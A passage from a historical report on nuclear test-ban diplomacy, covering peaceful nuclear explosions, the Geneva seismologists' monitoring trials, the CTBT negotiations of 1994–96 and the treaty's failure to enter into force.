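In 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a complete ban. A shared cap could no longer solve the problem, because once weapon tests were banned, even a one-kiloton explosion at a gas field might teach designers something they had no other legal way to learn. According to *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, a Livermore laboratory paper, the United States held that a complete ban had to cover peaceful explosions because any of them could advance weapons research. Ford had already told the Senate in July 1976 that controls on peaceful explosions must be consistent with a complete ban.

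Some supporters of a complete ban had criticised the PNET for giving peaceful explosions a formal place in a treaty, which they saw as one more barrier to a ban. At first they seemed to be right, since Morokhov pressed strongly for an exemption. One evening he and Timerbaev privately suggested to the Americans that each country could use the other's devices, that each could have full access to the other's designs, or that the two could develop the devices together. The American delegation paid little attention. Within two weeks, on 2 November 1977, Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would accept a moratorium on peaceful explosions for as long as a complete ban lasted.

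Brezhnev's offer depended on a treaty that the three governments never finished, so Soviet engineers kept setting off peaceful explosions. They paused during Gorbachev's first moratorium on weapon tests in 1985 and 1986, then resumed, and carried out the last one on 6 September 1988. When Gorbachev stopped weapon tests again in October 1989, he applied the halt to peaceful explosions too.

Peaceful explosions became an issue again when negotiations on the CTBT began in Geneva in 1994. The United States, Britain and France wanted to ban them, and Russia accepted this. China demanded an exemption, although it had never shown interest in using them. On 6 June 1996 it dropped the demand and proposed that a later review conference reconsider the question. Article VIII of the CTBT allows any party to raise the question at a conference ten years after the treaty enters into force. The conference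 could reopen it only by consensus, and any amendment would have to rule out military benefits. Since the CTBT is not in force, the ten years have not begun.

### Treaty or loss of interest?

Governments lost interest in using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours before the PNET could restrain them. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* says that Plowshare never demonstrated that large-scale nuclear excavation was technically or economically feasible. The Soviet Union carried out its last excavation experiment in December 1974, and by the mid-1980s environmental opposition had helped to end its river-diversion plans. The LTBT probably did more than the PNET to discourage such projects, because its rule on debris made every large excavation a diplomatic problem. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had told senators in 1963 that a canal through a small Central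 American country would be impossible without renegotiating the LTBT.

The 150-kiloton cap was also higher than the yield of any peaceful explosion the Soviet Union had carried out, the largest being the 140-kiloton one at Chagan. It did rule out the larger single explosions that Morokhov had wanted to keep available, and it closed an obvious way around the TTBT while both governments were still testing weapons.

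The Soviet programme's deep, contained explosions ended because Gorbachev wanted a complete ban on weapon tests and gave up peaceful explosions to support it, not because interest had faded. Seismic surveys and storage cavities had become regular industrial uses, although water leaked into many of the cavities and refineries refused oil from one contaminated field. Soviet ministries were still sponsoring explosions 11 years after Brezhnev's offer.

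## Which standing bodies and review clauses kept the work alive between treaties?

President Reagan cancelled the three-power talks on a complete test ban that had begun in 1977. Serious negotiations did not resume until 1994, according to Arnett's SIPRI chapter *The comprehensive nuclear test ban*. In the meantime, a committee of seismologists in Geneva designed and tried out most of the seismic network that the CTBT uses today. The test-ban treaties' own procedures for consultation and amendment achieved very little.

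### A committee that could not negotiate

From 1958 the Geneva disarmament conference occasionally invited seismologists to discuss how to detect underground tests. After one of these meetings, in July 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a steady agenda. This account comes from *The GSE Story* by Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who attended the same meeting. Sweden proposed the group to the conference in March 1976, and on 22 July the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE).

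The conference asked the group to specify an international monitoring system made up of a network of seismic stations, a way of sending their data, and centres to process it. The group had no authority to negotiate a treaty. This is normal for such expert groups, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) by VERTIC, a London organisation that works on checking compliance with treaties. Dahlman writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) that the group also had to confine itself to seismology for political reasons. Its members could therefore spend weeks on how to share records of an underground explosion without saying whether they supported a test ban.

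Experts from 27 countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. They came from both Cold War alliances and from countries outside them, including India. The Soviet Union missed the opening session but came to later ones, and China was taking part by 1986.

### What the rivals agreed to leave out

Early arguments within the group limited what it could study. *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), a confidential paper for the Canadian government, says that the American experts objected strongly to any work on estimating yields, so the group moved that subject to an appendix. This kept the group out of the dispute over Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit, which it might have helped to settle. Yield estimates mattered less for a complete ban, since a nuclear explosion of any size would break it.

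Members also disagreed about who should decide whether a tremor was a test. Basham had the impression that the Finns and Norwegians imagined a powerful centre that would analyse all the data. The Soviet expert wanted each government to reach its own verdict, using the shared data to supplement its national instruments. Basham expected the Americans to insist on this too, and the British position was similar. The Swedes conceded the point in private but kept pressing for the centres to collect as much data as possible.

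Governments could offer stations for the network without promising to take part in it, and somebody repeated this at the meeting for the benefit of the Eastern bloc. The Soviet expert, Passetchnik, promised a list of Soviet stations but was careful about releasing data. The American expert, Filson, hoped to see some Soviet records, so he suggested half-seriously that everyone send seismograms to Basham, who would measure the background noise at each station. Passetchnik replied that this would be far too much work for Basham.

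These rules probably explain why the rivals stayed, though Soviet and American records might reveal other motives. A government that opposed a ban gave up nothing by attending, saw other countries' data and methods, and could block any wording it disliked, because the group adopted its reports by consensus, while a government that wanted a ban could help remove a technical objection to it.

The timing of the group's mandate also helped. In 1978 the Dutch ambassador told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, as the Geneva body was then called, that the experts needed more time, and Sweden offered to host a data centre. In August 1979, while the three-power talks were still going on, the conference gave the group a new mandate with no end date. *Conference on Disarmament ends work for 1984* reports that in 1984 the conference could not even agree on the terms of a committee to consider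 a test ban. The seismologists still held their first worldwide trial that autumn, because the 1979 mandate remained in force and the conference only had to approve their sessions.

The political dispute did reach the group. In a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), it recorded that some delegations called its work "organically linked" with progress towards a treaty, while others held that such matters were outside its technical responsibilities. The group also proposed dates for its next session.

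The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) met regularly through years when the Geneva disarmament conference could not agree to negotiate on nuclear testing. VERTIC overstates this when it calls the GSE the only multilateral dialogue on disarmament that continued during the Cold War, because the same conference was negotiating on chemical weapons in 1984.

### Three trials

The group divided seismic data into two levels. Level I data were a few measurements from each signal, such as its arrival time, strength and dominant frequency. Level II data were mainly waveforms, the full record of the ground's movement, which a station would send only if asked about a particular event.

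The slow communications of the 1970s made this division necessary. Console puts the speed of a telex line at about 80 bits a second. A seismometer taking 20 four-byte readings a second would produce about 6.9 million bytes a day, which would take eight days to send by telex. A few measurements per tremor were easy to send, and the World Meteorological Organization let the group use its network for exchanging weather reports to do so.

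The group held three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes:

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | 75 stations in 37 countries | Similar to 1984 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations; 60 countries (Dahlman) or "over 50" (Console) |
| Data exchanged | Level I measurements | Level I measurements and waveforms | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request |
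| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, near Washington |

The first trial ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984. Most of the measurements went out over the weather network within a day, but the group's own report, *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), lists many faults. In several countries, staff typed the messages by hand or prepared them on punched paper tape, and all three centres had repeated trouble with badly coded messages. Some telex lines could not handle the incoming traffic, so participants passed on only part of it. Requests for missing messages then added to the load.

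The 75 stations were spread very unevenly around the globe, and only 15 tried to extract the full set of measurements. Some reported more than 20 events a day and others fewer than one. The work was easier and the measurements more precise at stations with digital equipment. The group concluded that every station in a future network should record continuously in digital form and meet common standards.

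Before the second trial, the members had to agree to share more data. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms. The following year the group decided to test the exchange of waveforms as well as measurements, according to a later report to the Conference on Disarmament. By the 1991 trial, direct computer links connected the four centres, and the exchange reached about 3.1 million bytes a day.

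Dahlman attributes two changes to the results of the 1991 trial and to rapid improvements in computers and communications. The group replaced the four centres with a single one, so several teams no longer had to process the same worldwide data. It also divided the stations into two tiers. About 50 primary stations would send their data continuously, and about 100 auxiliary stations would send theirs on request, to help analysts examine events the primary stations had detected.

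The third trial began in January 1995, after negotiations on the CTBT had begun. The plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. By Dahlman's count, the auxiliary network came close to its target, but the primary network, which mattered more for detection, was 15 stations short. The centre in Arlington, Virginia, still worked as a real monitoring service for five years. Its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, or more than 50 a day.

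### What the CTBT took over

Under the 1994 negotiating mandate, as reprinted by the Acronym Institute, the CTBT's negotiators were to take the group's work into account, and they adopted most of it. The treaty's seismic network keeps the basic design that the group had proposed by 1978, with the two tiers and single data centre that the group adopted after 1991. The American centre kept operating until early 2000 while its replacement in Vienna started up, and the last of its software reached Vienna in 2002. Many of the group's members continued the work as staff of the new organisation or as delegates to the committee that oversees monitoring.

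The treaty also keeps the political bargain that Basham saw emerging in 1977. The Vienna centre collects, analyses and distributes data, but each member government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

Dahlman says the seismic network served as a template for the treaty's three other kinds of monitoring, which use underwater sound, infrasound and airborne radioactivity. None of these had gone through 20 years of trials, because the group's mandate excluded them. Infrasound monitoring and the detection of radioactive noble gases were "in their infancy" when governments negotiated the treaty. Noble gases can seep out of an underground test and show that it was nuclear, which seismic waves cannot do. Governments had made the group easier to accept by restricting it to seismology, but this postponed some of the work that a complete ban would need.

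### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

A private agreement opened Soviet territory to foreign instruments faster than the GSE had. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. American scientists had the first one running at Karkaralinsk, in Kazakhstan, by July, and two more followed. Nine years earlier, Filson had been unable to get a few sample Soviet seismograms.

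The project measured the background noise near Semipalatinsk and showed how well the local rock carries weak signals. Both affect how small an explosion a network could detect. The project did not settle the argument about Soviet yields. The stations were installed during Gorbachev's halt on testing, so at first they had no Soviet tests to record. After testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet hosts had them switched off during each explosion.

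The stations had more effect on the political argument. American officials could no longer claim that the Soviet government would never admit foreign monitors. But the NRDC could not commit the American government to anything, and the Soviet side could end the access whenever it chose. The arrangement came together quickly because only one previously reluctant government had to approve it, and that government's new leader wanted to show that a ban could be verified. It might well have been impossible under Brezhnev, when the GSE was already meeting.

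### Commissions that had to wait for ratification

On paper, both the TTBT and the PNET provided for consultation. The TTBT of 1974 required the two governments to consult and answer each other's questions, but it had no body for this until its 1990 verification protocol added a Bilateral Consultative Commission. The PNET had a Joint Consultative Commission from the start, which under Article V was to discuss doubts about compliance, take account of new technology and consider amendments.

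These were useful tasks, and the PNET's commission could in principle have developed the treaty's rules as seismology improved. But neither treaty entered into force until December 1990, so neither commission could begin work before then. When the Americans suspected breaches of the 150-kiloton limit, they therefore had to raise them through ordinary diplomatic channels. Ifft recalls that the charges reached the public mostly through leaks to conservative newspaper columnists.

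By then Soviet testing had ended and American testing would end in less than two years, so ratification came too late for either commission to do much.

### The 1991 attempt to amend the LTBT

The LTBT's amendment procedure offered a possible shortcut to a complete ban. Any party could propose an amendment, and if a third of the parties asked for a conference, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had to convene one. In August 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed an amendment to extend the treaty's prohibitions to every environment, including underground. Enough countries had backed the request for a conference by late March 1989, and it met in January 1991, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a history from the US Department of State.

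The sponsors could call a conference, but an amendment needed the support of a majority of the parties, including all three original parties. The United States, one of those three, did not want a complete ban at that point and told the other participants that it would block any amendment. The conference therefore never voted on the proposal. Instead, it voted 74 to 2, with the United States and Britain against, to let its president continue consultations.

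Even a successful amendment would not have bound France and China, which had not joined the LTBT. It would also have needed a verification system, and the only one that many countries had tested together was the GSE's, which had its second trial that same year. The conference put American and British opposition on record and may have encouraged other governments to demand a ban in other forums, though that demand was much older than the conference.

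### Why the experts' work grew

A conference that was already meeting could start the GSE with a single decision, but the two commissions had to wait for ratification. The amendment needed the consent of the governments it would have stopped from testing.

Taking part in the trials was also worthwhile even if no ban ever came. A country that installed a digital seismometer kept it afterwards, and earthquake agencies used the bulletins from the third trial to improve their own. Each trial also exposed specific faults for the seismologists to fix in the next, and they had time to do so because the group had only two chairmen in 20 years.

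This growth depended on the group's lack of power. It could not make a government share a seismogram or stop a test. It had a design by 1978 and a working trial by 1984, but governments did not seriously negotiate a complete ban for another ten years. The amendment procedure, by contrast, could have banned underground tests for every country that accepted the change, so the United States would not let it succeed. Daley calls the GSE an imperfect model because its work took two decades and relied on arms-control institutions that already existed.

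Much of the praise for the GSE comes from people with a stake in its reputation. Dahlman chaired it for 13 years, and both he and VERTIC have proposed new scientific groups modeled on it. Their account of the GSE's contribution to the CTBT is easy to check against the treaty's monitoring system, but their claim that its work made agreement easier is harder to test, because the final negotiations also depended on changes in Moscow and Washington that were outside seismologists' control.

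The GSE meets one test of whether earlier work helped, because it gave the negotiators of 1994 to 1996 a method and an organisation that they would otherwise have had to build. But none of the three earlier treaties created the GSE. Governments set it up because they had failed to agree on a complete ban. The standing bodies that the treaties did provide for contributed almost nothing.

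## Why was a complete ban agreed in 1996 and not in 1963 or 1980?

In July 1963 Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections, and the US Joint Chiefs would not accept an end to testing. By 1980 American, Soviet and British negotiators had largely settled the dispute over inspections, but the American military and weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing. The CTBT became possible because the Soviet Union, France and the United States all stopped testing before negotiations began in 1994. Most of the pressure to stop came from outside the test-ban treaties, through protests in Kazakhstan, a French election and an amendment to an American spending bill. The earlier treaties mattered more in the negotiations that followed.

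### How close the talks of 1977–80 came

President Carter had campaigned for a complete ban. The Soviet Union put forward a revised draft treaty in February 1977, and talks with the United States and Britain opened in Geneva on 3 October. According to *Unfinished Business*, Johnson's (2009) history of the CTBT negotiations, John Edmonds, who led the British delegation, recalled three differences of principle at the start: how intrusive verification should be, whether to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions, and whether the treaty should wait until France and China joined.

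Brezhnev's offer of a moratorium on peaceful explosions, made a month later, eased one of these disputes. The dispute over inspections took longer to settle, because the United States wanted them to be mandatory and the Soviet Union offered voluntary ones. Before the December round, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* reported that officials had agreed on recommendations about the treaty's duration, peaceful explosions and seismic stations, but that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was withholding its agreement on inspections. After the round, *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)* reported to President Carter that the American team had spent much of the time answering detailed Soviet questions about its proposals.

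The United States eventually accepted the Soviet approach, under which any party could ask to inspect a suspicious site as often as it liked if it gave its reasons. The other government would either let inspectors in or explain why a visit was unnecessary. According to the National Academies, American officials had concluded that a government that had tested in secret would almost certainly keep inspectors out, whether or not the treaty required it to admit them, and that its refusal would count as evidence against it in either case. This reasoning did not depend on better instruments. In 1963 it would have made the dispute over three inspections or seven much less important, though it might not have satisfied the Senate.

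The two superpowers also agreed to accept ten unmanned seismic stations each, with encryption to protect the data from tampering. The Soviet Union had offered three in 1963. Britain refused to take ten because its territory was much smaller, but the Soviet Union insisted on equal numbers, and the two countries never settled the dispute.

The State Department's official history says instead that the Soviet government refused on-site inspections. Both accounts can be true if the official history means inspections the host could not decline, which Moscow never accepted.

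Some of this progress may have come from the treaties of 1974 and 1976. Gallagher, whom Johnson quotes, calls them a "dry run" in which the superpowers worked out together how to verify a limit. The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev thought the PNET's intrusive procedures had laid some groundwork for later ones. This is plausible because Soviet officials had agreed to foreign observers only a year and a half before the talks began. But the seismic stations were updated versions of the "black boxes" of the early 1960s, an idea that came from the failed talks on a complete ban, not from any treaty.

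### Why Carter's treaty shrank

Once a ban looked possible, its opponents in the Department of Energy and among the Joint Chiefs argued that the Soviet Union could cheat with small explosions. They pressed for a new, lower threshold instead. Advocates of a complete ban had feared that the TTBT would encourage such proposals, although Eisenhower had proposed a threshold long before the TTBT.

According to Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests*, the opponents' main argument then shifted from whether the United States could detect cheating to whether its own weapons would stay reliable. The laboratories said they needed occasional tests to remain confident in an ageing arsenal, and their British counterparts at Aldermaston supported them. This objection was harder to meet than the one about verification, because better seismometers could not resolve it and a treaty that allowed the tests would no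 longer be a complete ban.

Carter tried to satisfy the opponents by proposing a treaty that would last only five years. Under further pressure, he cut this to three and promised that the Senate would vote again before any renewal. He also accepted continued explosions with yields of up to 100 pounds of TNT. The short duration helped diplomatically because it let the Soviet Union postpone its demands about peaceful explosions and about France and China. But American officials could not agree whether to keep the option of testing after three years or commit in advance to testing. The House Armed Services Committee called the result "the worst of both the political and military worlds", and peace groups would not endorse it.

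Carter's policy was also inconsistent towards China, which was still testing in the air. Burr (2010) reports in *The Test Ban Challenge*, a collection of declassified documents, that Carter offered to help the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, with underground testing, which dismayed State Department officials.

SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear forces, took priority over the test ban. Carter put off the difficult decisions on the ban because he needed senior officers to support SALT II in the Senate, and many of them were worried about a test ban. After Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in May 1979, her government chose to buy the American Trident missile, for which Britain would have to design and test a new warhead.

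The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the chance of ratifying SALT II, and with it Carter's chance of returning to the test ban. In the autumn of 1980 the United States also accused the Soviet Union of testing above the TTBT's 150-kiloton limit, so the treaty, still unratified, was now adding to the mistrust between the two governments. The talks went into recess after Reagan's election that November and never resumed.

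The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, blames the failure to agree a complete ban in 1980 on the collapse of détente and on opposition inside the American government. The opposition harmed the talks before détente collapsed. Carter had already cut the proposed treaty's duration to three years, and the talks had slowed, when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

### The Soviet Union stops

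Gorbachev announced a moratorium on nuclear testing in August 1985 and kept to it for 19 months, but no other nuclear power joined him. His military wanted to resume testing, and he let it do so in February 1987, after the first American test of that year.

The next Soviet halt began with a leak in February 1989, when two underground tests at Semipalatinsk released unexpected amounts of radioactivity. Olzhas Suleimenov, a popular Kazakh poet, used a television appearance to call viewers to a protest in the capital, Almaty. To his surprise, tens of thousands came. They started a movement that combined fear of contamination with Kazakh nationalism, and named it Nevada–Semipalatinsk after the main American and Soviet test sites. Johnson writes that the movement is widely credited with forcing Moscow to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989.

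The Soviet government then promised to close the site by 1993, but Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed it on 29 August 1991, a week after a failed coup in Moscow.

The Soviet military still had its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. In October 1990 four Greenpeace campaigners landed there and measured high levels of radioactivity around old test shafts before the authorities arrested them. The Soviet Union went ahead that month with what became its last nuclear test, and other governments criticised it strongly at the United Nations. Gorbachev declared another moratorium on 5 October 1991. A leaked memo of February 1992 showed that Boris Yeltsin, who had taken over in Russia, was willing to resume testing, but he extended the moratorium after campaigners publicised the memo.

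Johnson coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign from 1988 to 1992, so she took part in the events she describes and may give the protesters too much credit. The Soviet Union had other reasons to stop testing, since it was running out of money and losing control of its republics. On either account, the earlier treaties had little to do with the decision. The LTBT prohibited underground tests only if they spread debris outside the testing country's borders, so it did not protect the people who lived near the test shafts.

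### An amendment to a spending bill

France had tested without a pause since 1960. In the regional elections of March 1992, President Mitterrand's Socialists did badly, and the Greens, who opposed testing, won almost 15 percent of the vote. On 8 April Mitterrand suspended French tests, apparently to the surprise of the military, which was already preparing that year's series. He warned within days that France would have to look after its defence if the other nuclear powers were "stubborn". Johnson thinks Mitterrand may have expected them to keep testing, which would have let France take credit for stopping and resume when it was ready.

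Mitterrand's decision helped a group of American senators who wanted a moratorium on nuclear testing. Mark Hatfield, a Republican, had supported a freeze on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. James Exon, a Democrat, had visited the Nevada test site in 1991 and reportedly found the devastation shocking. George Mitchell led the Democratic majority. Hatfield put the moratorium into two bills, one on defence and the other on energy and water projects. It was dropped from the defence bill in negotiations between the two chambers, but Hatfield, the senior Republican on the committee that handled the energy bill, kept it in that one. In September 1992 the moratorium passed the Senate by 55 to 40 and the House by 224 to 151.

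The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment had four main provisions:

- The United States would not test for nine months.
- After that it could carry out at most 15 tests before 30 September 1996, mainly for safety and reliability. Up to three of these could be British.
- The government had to seek a complete ban by the same date.
- From then on the United States could not test unless another country did.

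President George H. W. Bush opposed the bill's limits on testing, and his defense secretary and national security adviser lobbied against them. But he could not veto only part of a bill, and this one also contained money for several states that mattered to his re-election, including Texas. He signed it on 2 October 1992 and called the limits "highly objectionable".

Johnson argues from this episode that the American halt was not a strategic adjustment to the end of the Cold War, because the people in charge of strategy fought it. She is right about the Bush administration, but the end of the Cold War still helps to explain why the senators won. In the mid-1980s the House had tried to cut off money for tests above one kiloton, and the Pentagon had defeated the attempt by warning of Soviet cheating. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia had stopped testing, and neither change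 was a result of the test-ban treaties.

### Clinton keeps the halt

The last American nuclear test took place in September 1992, four months before President Clinton took office, although some accounts credit him with ending the tests. The law already prohibited more tests until July 1993, and Clinton had to choose whether to use the 15 that it allowed after that.

Clinton nearly used some of them. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador at the Geneva talks, says in an interview published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, that Clinton was at one point on the verge of asking for nine tests, three of them for Britain's Trident warhead. Robert Bell, an official on Clinton's National Security Council, wanted a treaty that would permit explosions of up to one kiloton.

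Thomas Graham, the deputy head of the arms control agency, recalls that he was the only person at the first senior meeting to argue against more tests. He said they were unnecessary and not worth risking the extension of the NPT, which was due for decision in 1995. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, asked for time to hear from the laboratories and their critics, and concluded that the arsenal did not need more tests. The law also discouraged testing, because the government could test a safety improvement only if it planned to install it, and installation would have been expensive. On 3 July 1993 Clinton extended the moratorium. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop too.

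China was now the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing. When it tested on 5 October 1993, VERTIC, the London verification group, published the time and place within hours. China first blamed an earthquake and then admitted the test. Amid the publicity that followed, it committed for the first time to a complete ban "no later than 1996".

### What the NPT extension bought

Negotiations opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The governments without nuclear weapons had an unusual advantage because the NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. The NPT's preamble repeated the LTBT's promise to seek an end to all nuclear tests.

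At the 1990 NPT review conference, Mexico had shown how these governments might use the promise when it insisted on a commitment to negotiate a complete ban. The United States would accept only wording that put "step-by-step negotiations" with the Soviet Union first, much as Reagan had offered in 1986. Neither country gave way, and the conference ended without a final document. American officials were therefore using the prospect of gradual limits as a reason to avoid talks on a complete ban.

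The non-aligned countries hoped to finish the CTBT before the 1995 NPT conference. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the talks, prepared a complete draft in mid-1994 to speed them up. France, Britain and China objected so strongly that he never presented it. France wanted to delay any decision until after its presidential election in May 1995. Its ambassador also reversed the bargain, warning that France might reconsider its commitment to a test ban if members failed to extend the NPT indefinitely.

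The nuclear powers made concessions as the 1995 NPT conference approached. In January the United States dropped its demand for a special right to leave the test ban after ten years. France and Britain withdrew a proposal that would have let them carry out safety tests in "exceptional circumstances". In May the NPT's members extended it indefinitely and adopted principles that called for completing a test ban no later than 1996. American law and China's pledge already pointed to that year, but the conference made it a commitment to every member of the NPT.

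This is the clearest link between the LTBT and the CTBT, because diplomats used the promise of 1963 to press the governments that had made it. But the pressure worked because the NPT was about to expire, which had nothing to do with the LTBT. Non-aligned countries had also demanded a complete ban during the NPT negotiations, and would probably have done so whatever the LTBT's preamble said.

China and France used the remaining time to test. China tested within days of the NPT decision, and France's new president, Jacques Chirac, announced in June that he would end Mitterrand's moratorium. France carried out six tests in the South Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, despite protests around the world. China tested for the last time on 29 July 1996, as the negotiations were ending. Both countries said they needed the data before they could stop for good, according to IPPNW's *30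 years later* (2026), an anniversary article from an international physicians' group. The United States and the Soviet Union had also used the time before the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976 to test.

### From four pounds to zero

The five nuclear powers held private talks in Geneva alongside the main negotiations. Ledogar recalls that they were content to let the larger conference work out what the treaty would prohibit while they tried to agree on what it would not prohibit. The British ambassador described the treaty as "banning the bang and not banning the bomb".

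They disagreed about how big an explosion had to be before it counted as a test. Johnson gives the yields that each government wanted to exempt in 1994:

| Government | Yield to remain legal, in TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms (4 pounds) |
| Britain | About 45 kilograms |
| Russia | 10 tonnes |
| France | 100 to 300 tonnes |
| China | Officially none; perhaps 500 tonnes if the others insisted on an exemption |

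The American figure came from a safety standard. Engineers consider a warhead safe against accidents if a sharp blow, such as a bullet, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. American laboratories had learned to run experiments at about this level during Eisenhower's moratorium and wanted to continue. Ledogar says that Russia and China objected because they lacked the same skill, so an exemption that small would have helped only the Americans. A larger exemption would have suited Russian and Chinese laboratories better but made the treaty look like another partial ban. Zero was the only figure that gave none of the five an obvious advantage.

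The American government had also become less committed to allowing experiments with yields of up to 4 pounds. In August 1995 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises it, reported that experiments this small would add little to confidence in existing weapons. That month France and the United States each committed to a ban on nuclear explosions of any yield. France was about to resume testing and probably hoped to soften the protests. Britain followed in September, and Russia had agreed by the following spring. China gave up its separate demand that peaceful explosions be allowed in June 1996.

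Verification cannot explain the choice. No monitoring network could detect an explosion equal to 4 pounds of TNT, and even today's network would have trouble detecting most of the yields in the table. In 1995 the American government accepted the risk of undetected small tests because it no longer thought such tests were worth much.

### What the laboratories received

The five powers made sure that the treaty would not stop them from maintaining their weapons by other means. In the American programme, called stockpile stewardship, engineers take weapons apart, inspect them and replace worn components. They can test nearly every part of a warhead separately, and can set off its ordinary explosive with a heavy substitute in place of the nuclear material. Scientists then use computer models, checked against data from past tests, to estimate how the complete weapon would perform.

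Stewardship gave Clinton an answer to the reliability argument that had weakened Carter's treaty. It was also expensive. The government requested $9.243 billion for work of this kind in fiscal year 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Clinton announced six safeguards with the zero-yield decision on 11 August 1995. The United States would:

- run a stewardship programme;
- keep its weapons laboratories modern and able to attract good scientists;
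- keep a basic ability to resume testing;
- improve its monitoring of other countries;
- improve its intelligence on their nuclear programmes;
- be prepared to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify a type of weapon that was critical to deterrence.

Most of this list repeats the Joint Chiefs' safeguards of 1963, with stewardship in place of the "aggressive" programme of underground tests. The sixth safeguard is new, but it relies on a clause that the LTBT's negotiators drafted in Moscow, which lets a country withdraw if its supreme interests are in danger. The 1963 safeguards had committed a president to more testing, but the 1995 safeguards helped another president give up testing, because the laboratories could now keep their staff and budgets without it.

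### Around India's veto

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. India had first called for a halt to testing in 1954, but in 1996 it would not accept the treaty. It wanted the CTBT to prohibit simulations and other non-explosive work on weapons, and to commit the five powers to negotiate the elimination of their arsenals. It also objected to a rule that the treaty could not enter into force unless India ratified it.

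Ledogar believed that India was adding demands it knew the five powers would refuse, because Indian politicians who wanted to test were gaining influence. India tested in May 1998, which supports his view. But India's complaints were not only a pretext. Indonesia had also wanted to prohibit testing by supercomputer, and IPPNW lists the exemption for such methods and the lack of a commitment to disarmament among the main disputes of that summer. India had refused to join the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and in 1995 other governments had extended that treaty indefinitely.

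In August India prevented the conference from adopting the text or sending it to New York. Four years earlier, some governments had raised last-minute objections to the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Ledogar, its supporters warned them that if they blocked the treaty in the negotiating room, everyone else would meet across the street and agree on it there. This time the other governments carried out that threat, and Australia submitted the same text to the UN General Assembly as a national proposal. The assembly decides by vote, and on 10 September 1996 it adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against.

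The treaty's supporters had learned this tactic from chemical weapons diplomacy, but most of the seismic network in the text they adopted came from the Group of Scientific Experts. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, six days before the deadline in the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, and all five nuclear powers signed it that day.

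## Is the 1996 ban holding without being in force?

No country has openly tested a nuclear weapon after signing the CTBT. India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out all the declared tests since the treaty opened for signature, and none of them has signed it. But in February 2026 the United States accused two signatories, Russia and China, of secret explosions too small for the treaty's monitoring network to identify. Inspectors could investigate such a charge if the treaty were in force, but nine more governments must ratify it first.

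### Forty-four vetoes

Many treaties enter into force once a certain number of states have ratified them, but the CTBT requires ratification by 44 named states. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes these as states that have nuclear weapons or might be able to build them. The drafters chose states that were taking part in the Geneva conference in 1996 and had power or research reactors listed by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

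Britain, Russia and China pressed for a strict rule because they did not want to give up testing for good while India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes outside the NPT, remained free to test. The reactor criterion covered those three along with 41 other countries, which avoided singling them out. An earlier draft had relied on a list of countries hosting monitoring facilities, but India withdrew its stations from the network.

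India objected to the rule that the treaty could not enter into force without India's ratification, because it had already said it would not sign. The rule did not legally bind India to anything. But the treaty also provides for conferences on speeding up ratification if it is not in force three years after opening for signature, and Indian diplomats feared that other governments would use these to organise sanctions. The conferences have only issued appeals and cannot waive a required ratification, so in practice the rule gave India a veto.

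Nine states are keeping the treaty from entering into force, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

If the CTBT had required ratification by only the five recognised nuclear powers, it would still not be in force, because it lacks ratifications from the United States, China and Russia. It would have entered into force long ago if it had required ratification by any 65 states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, but only for the states that had ratified it. Inspectors could then have visited Britain or France but not Nevada or the Chinese test site at Lop Nur.

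### The Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held it in committee for two years. When Democrats demanded action in the autumn of 1999, the Republican leadership offered a vote within days, which left supporters little time to win more votes. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few Republicans insisted on going ahead. On 13 October, the Senate voted 48 for the treaty and 51 against, 19 short of the 67 votes needed.

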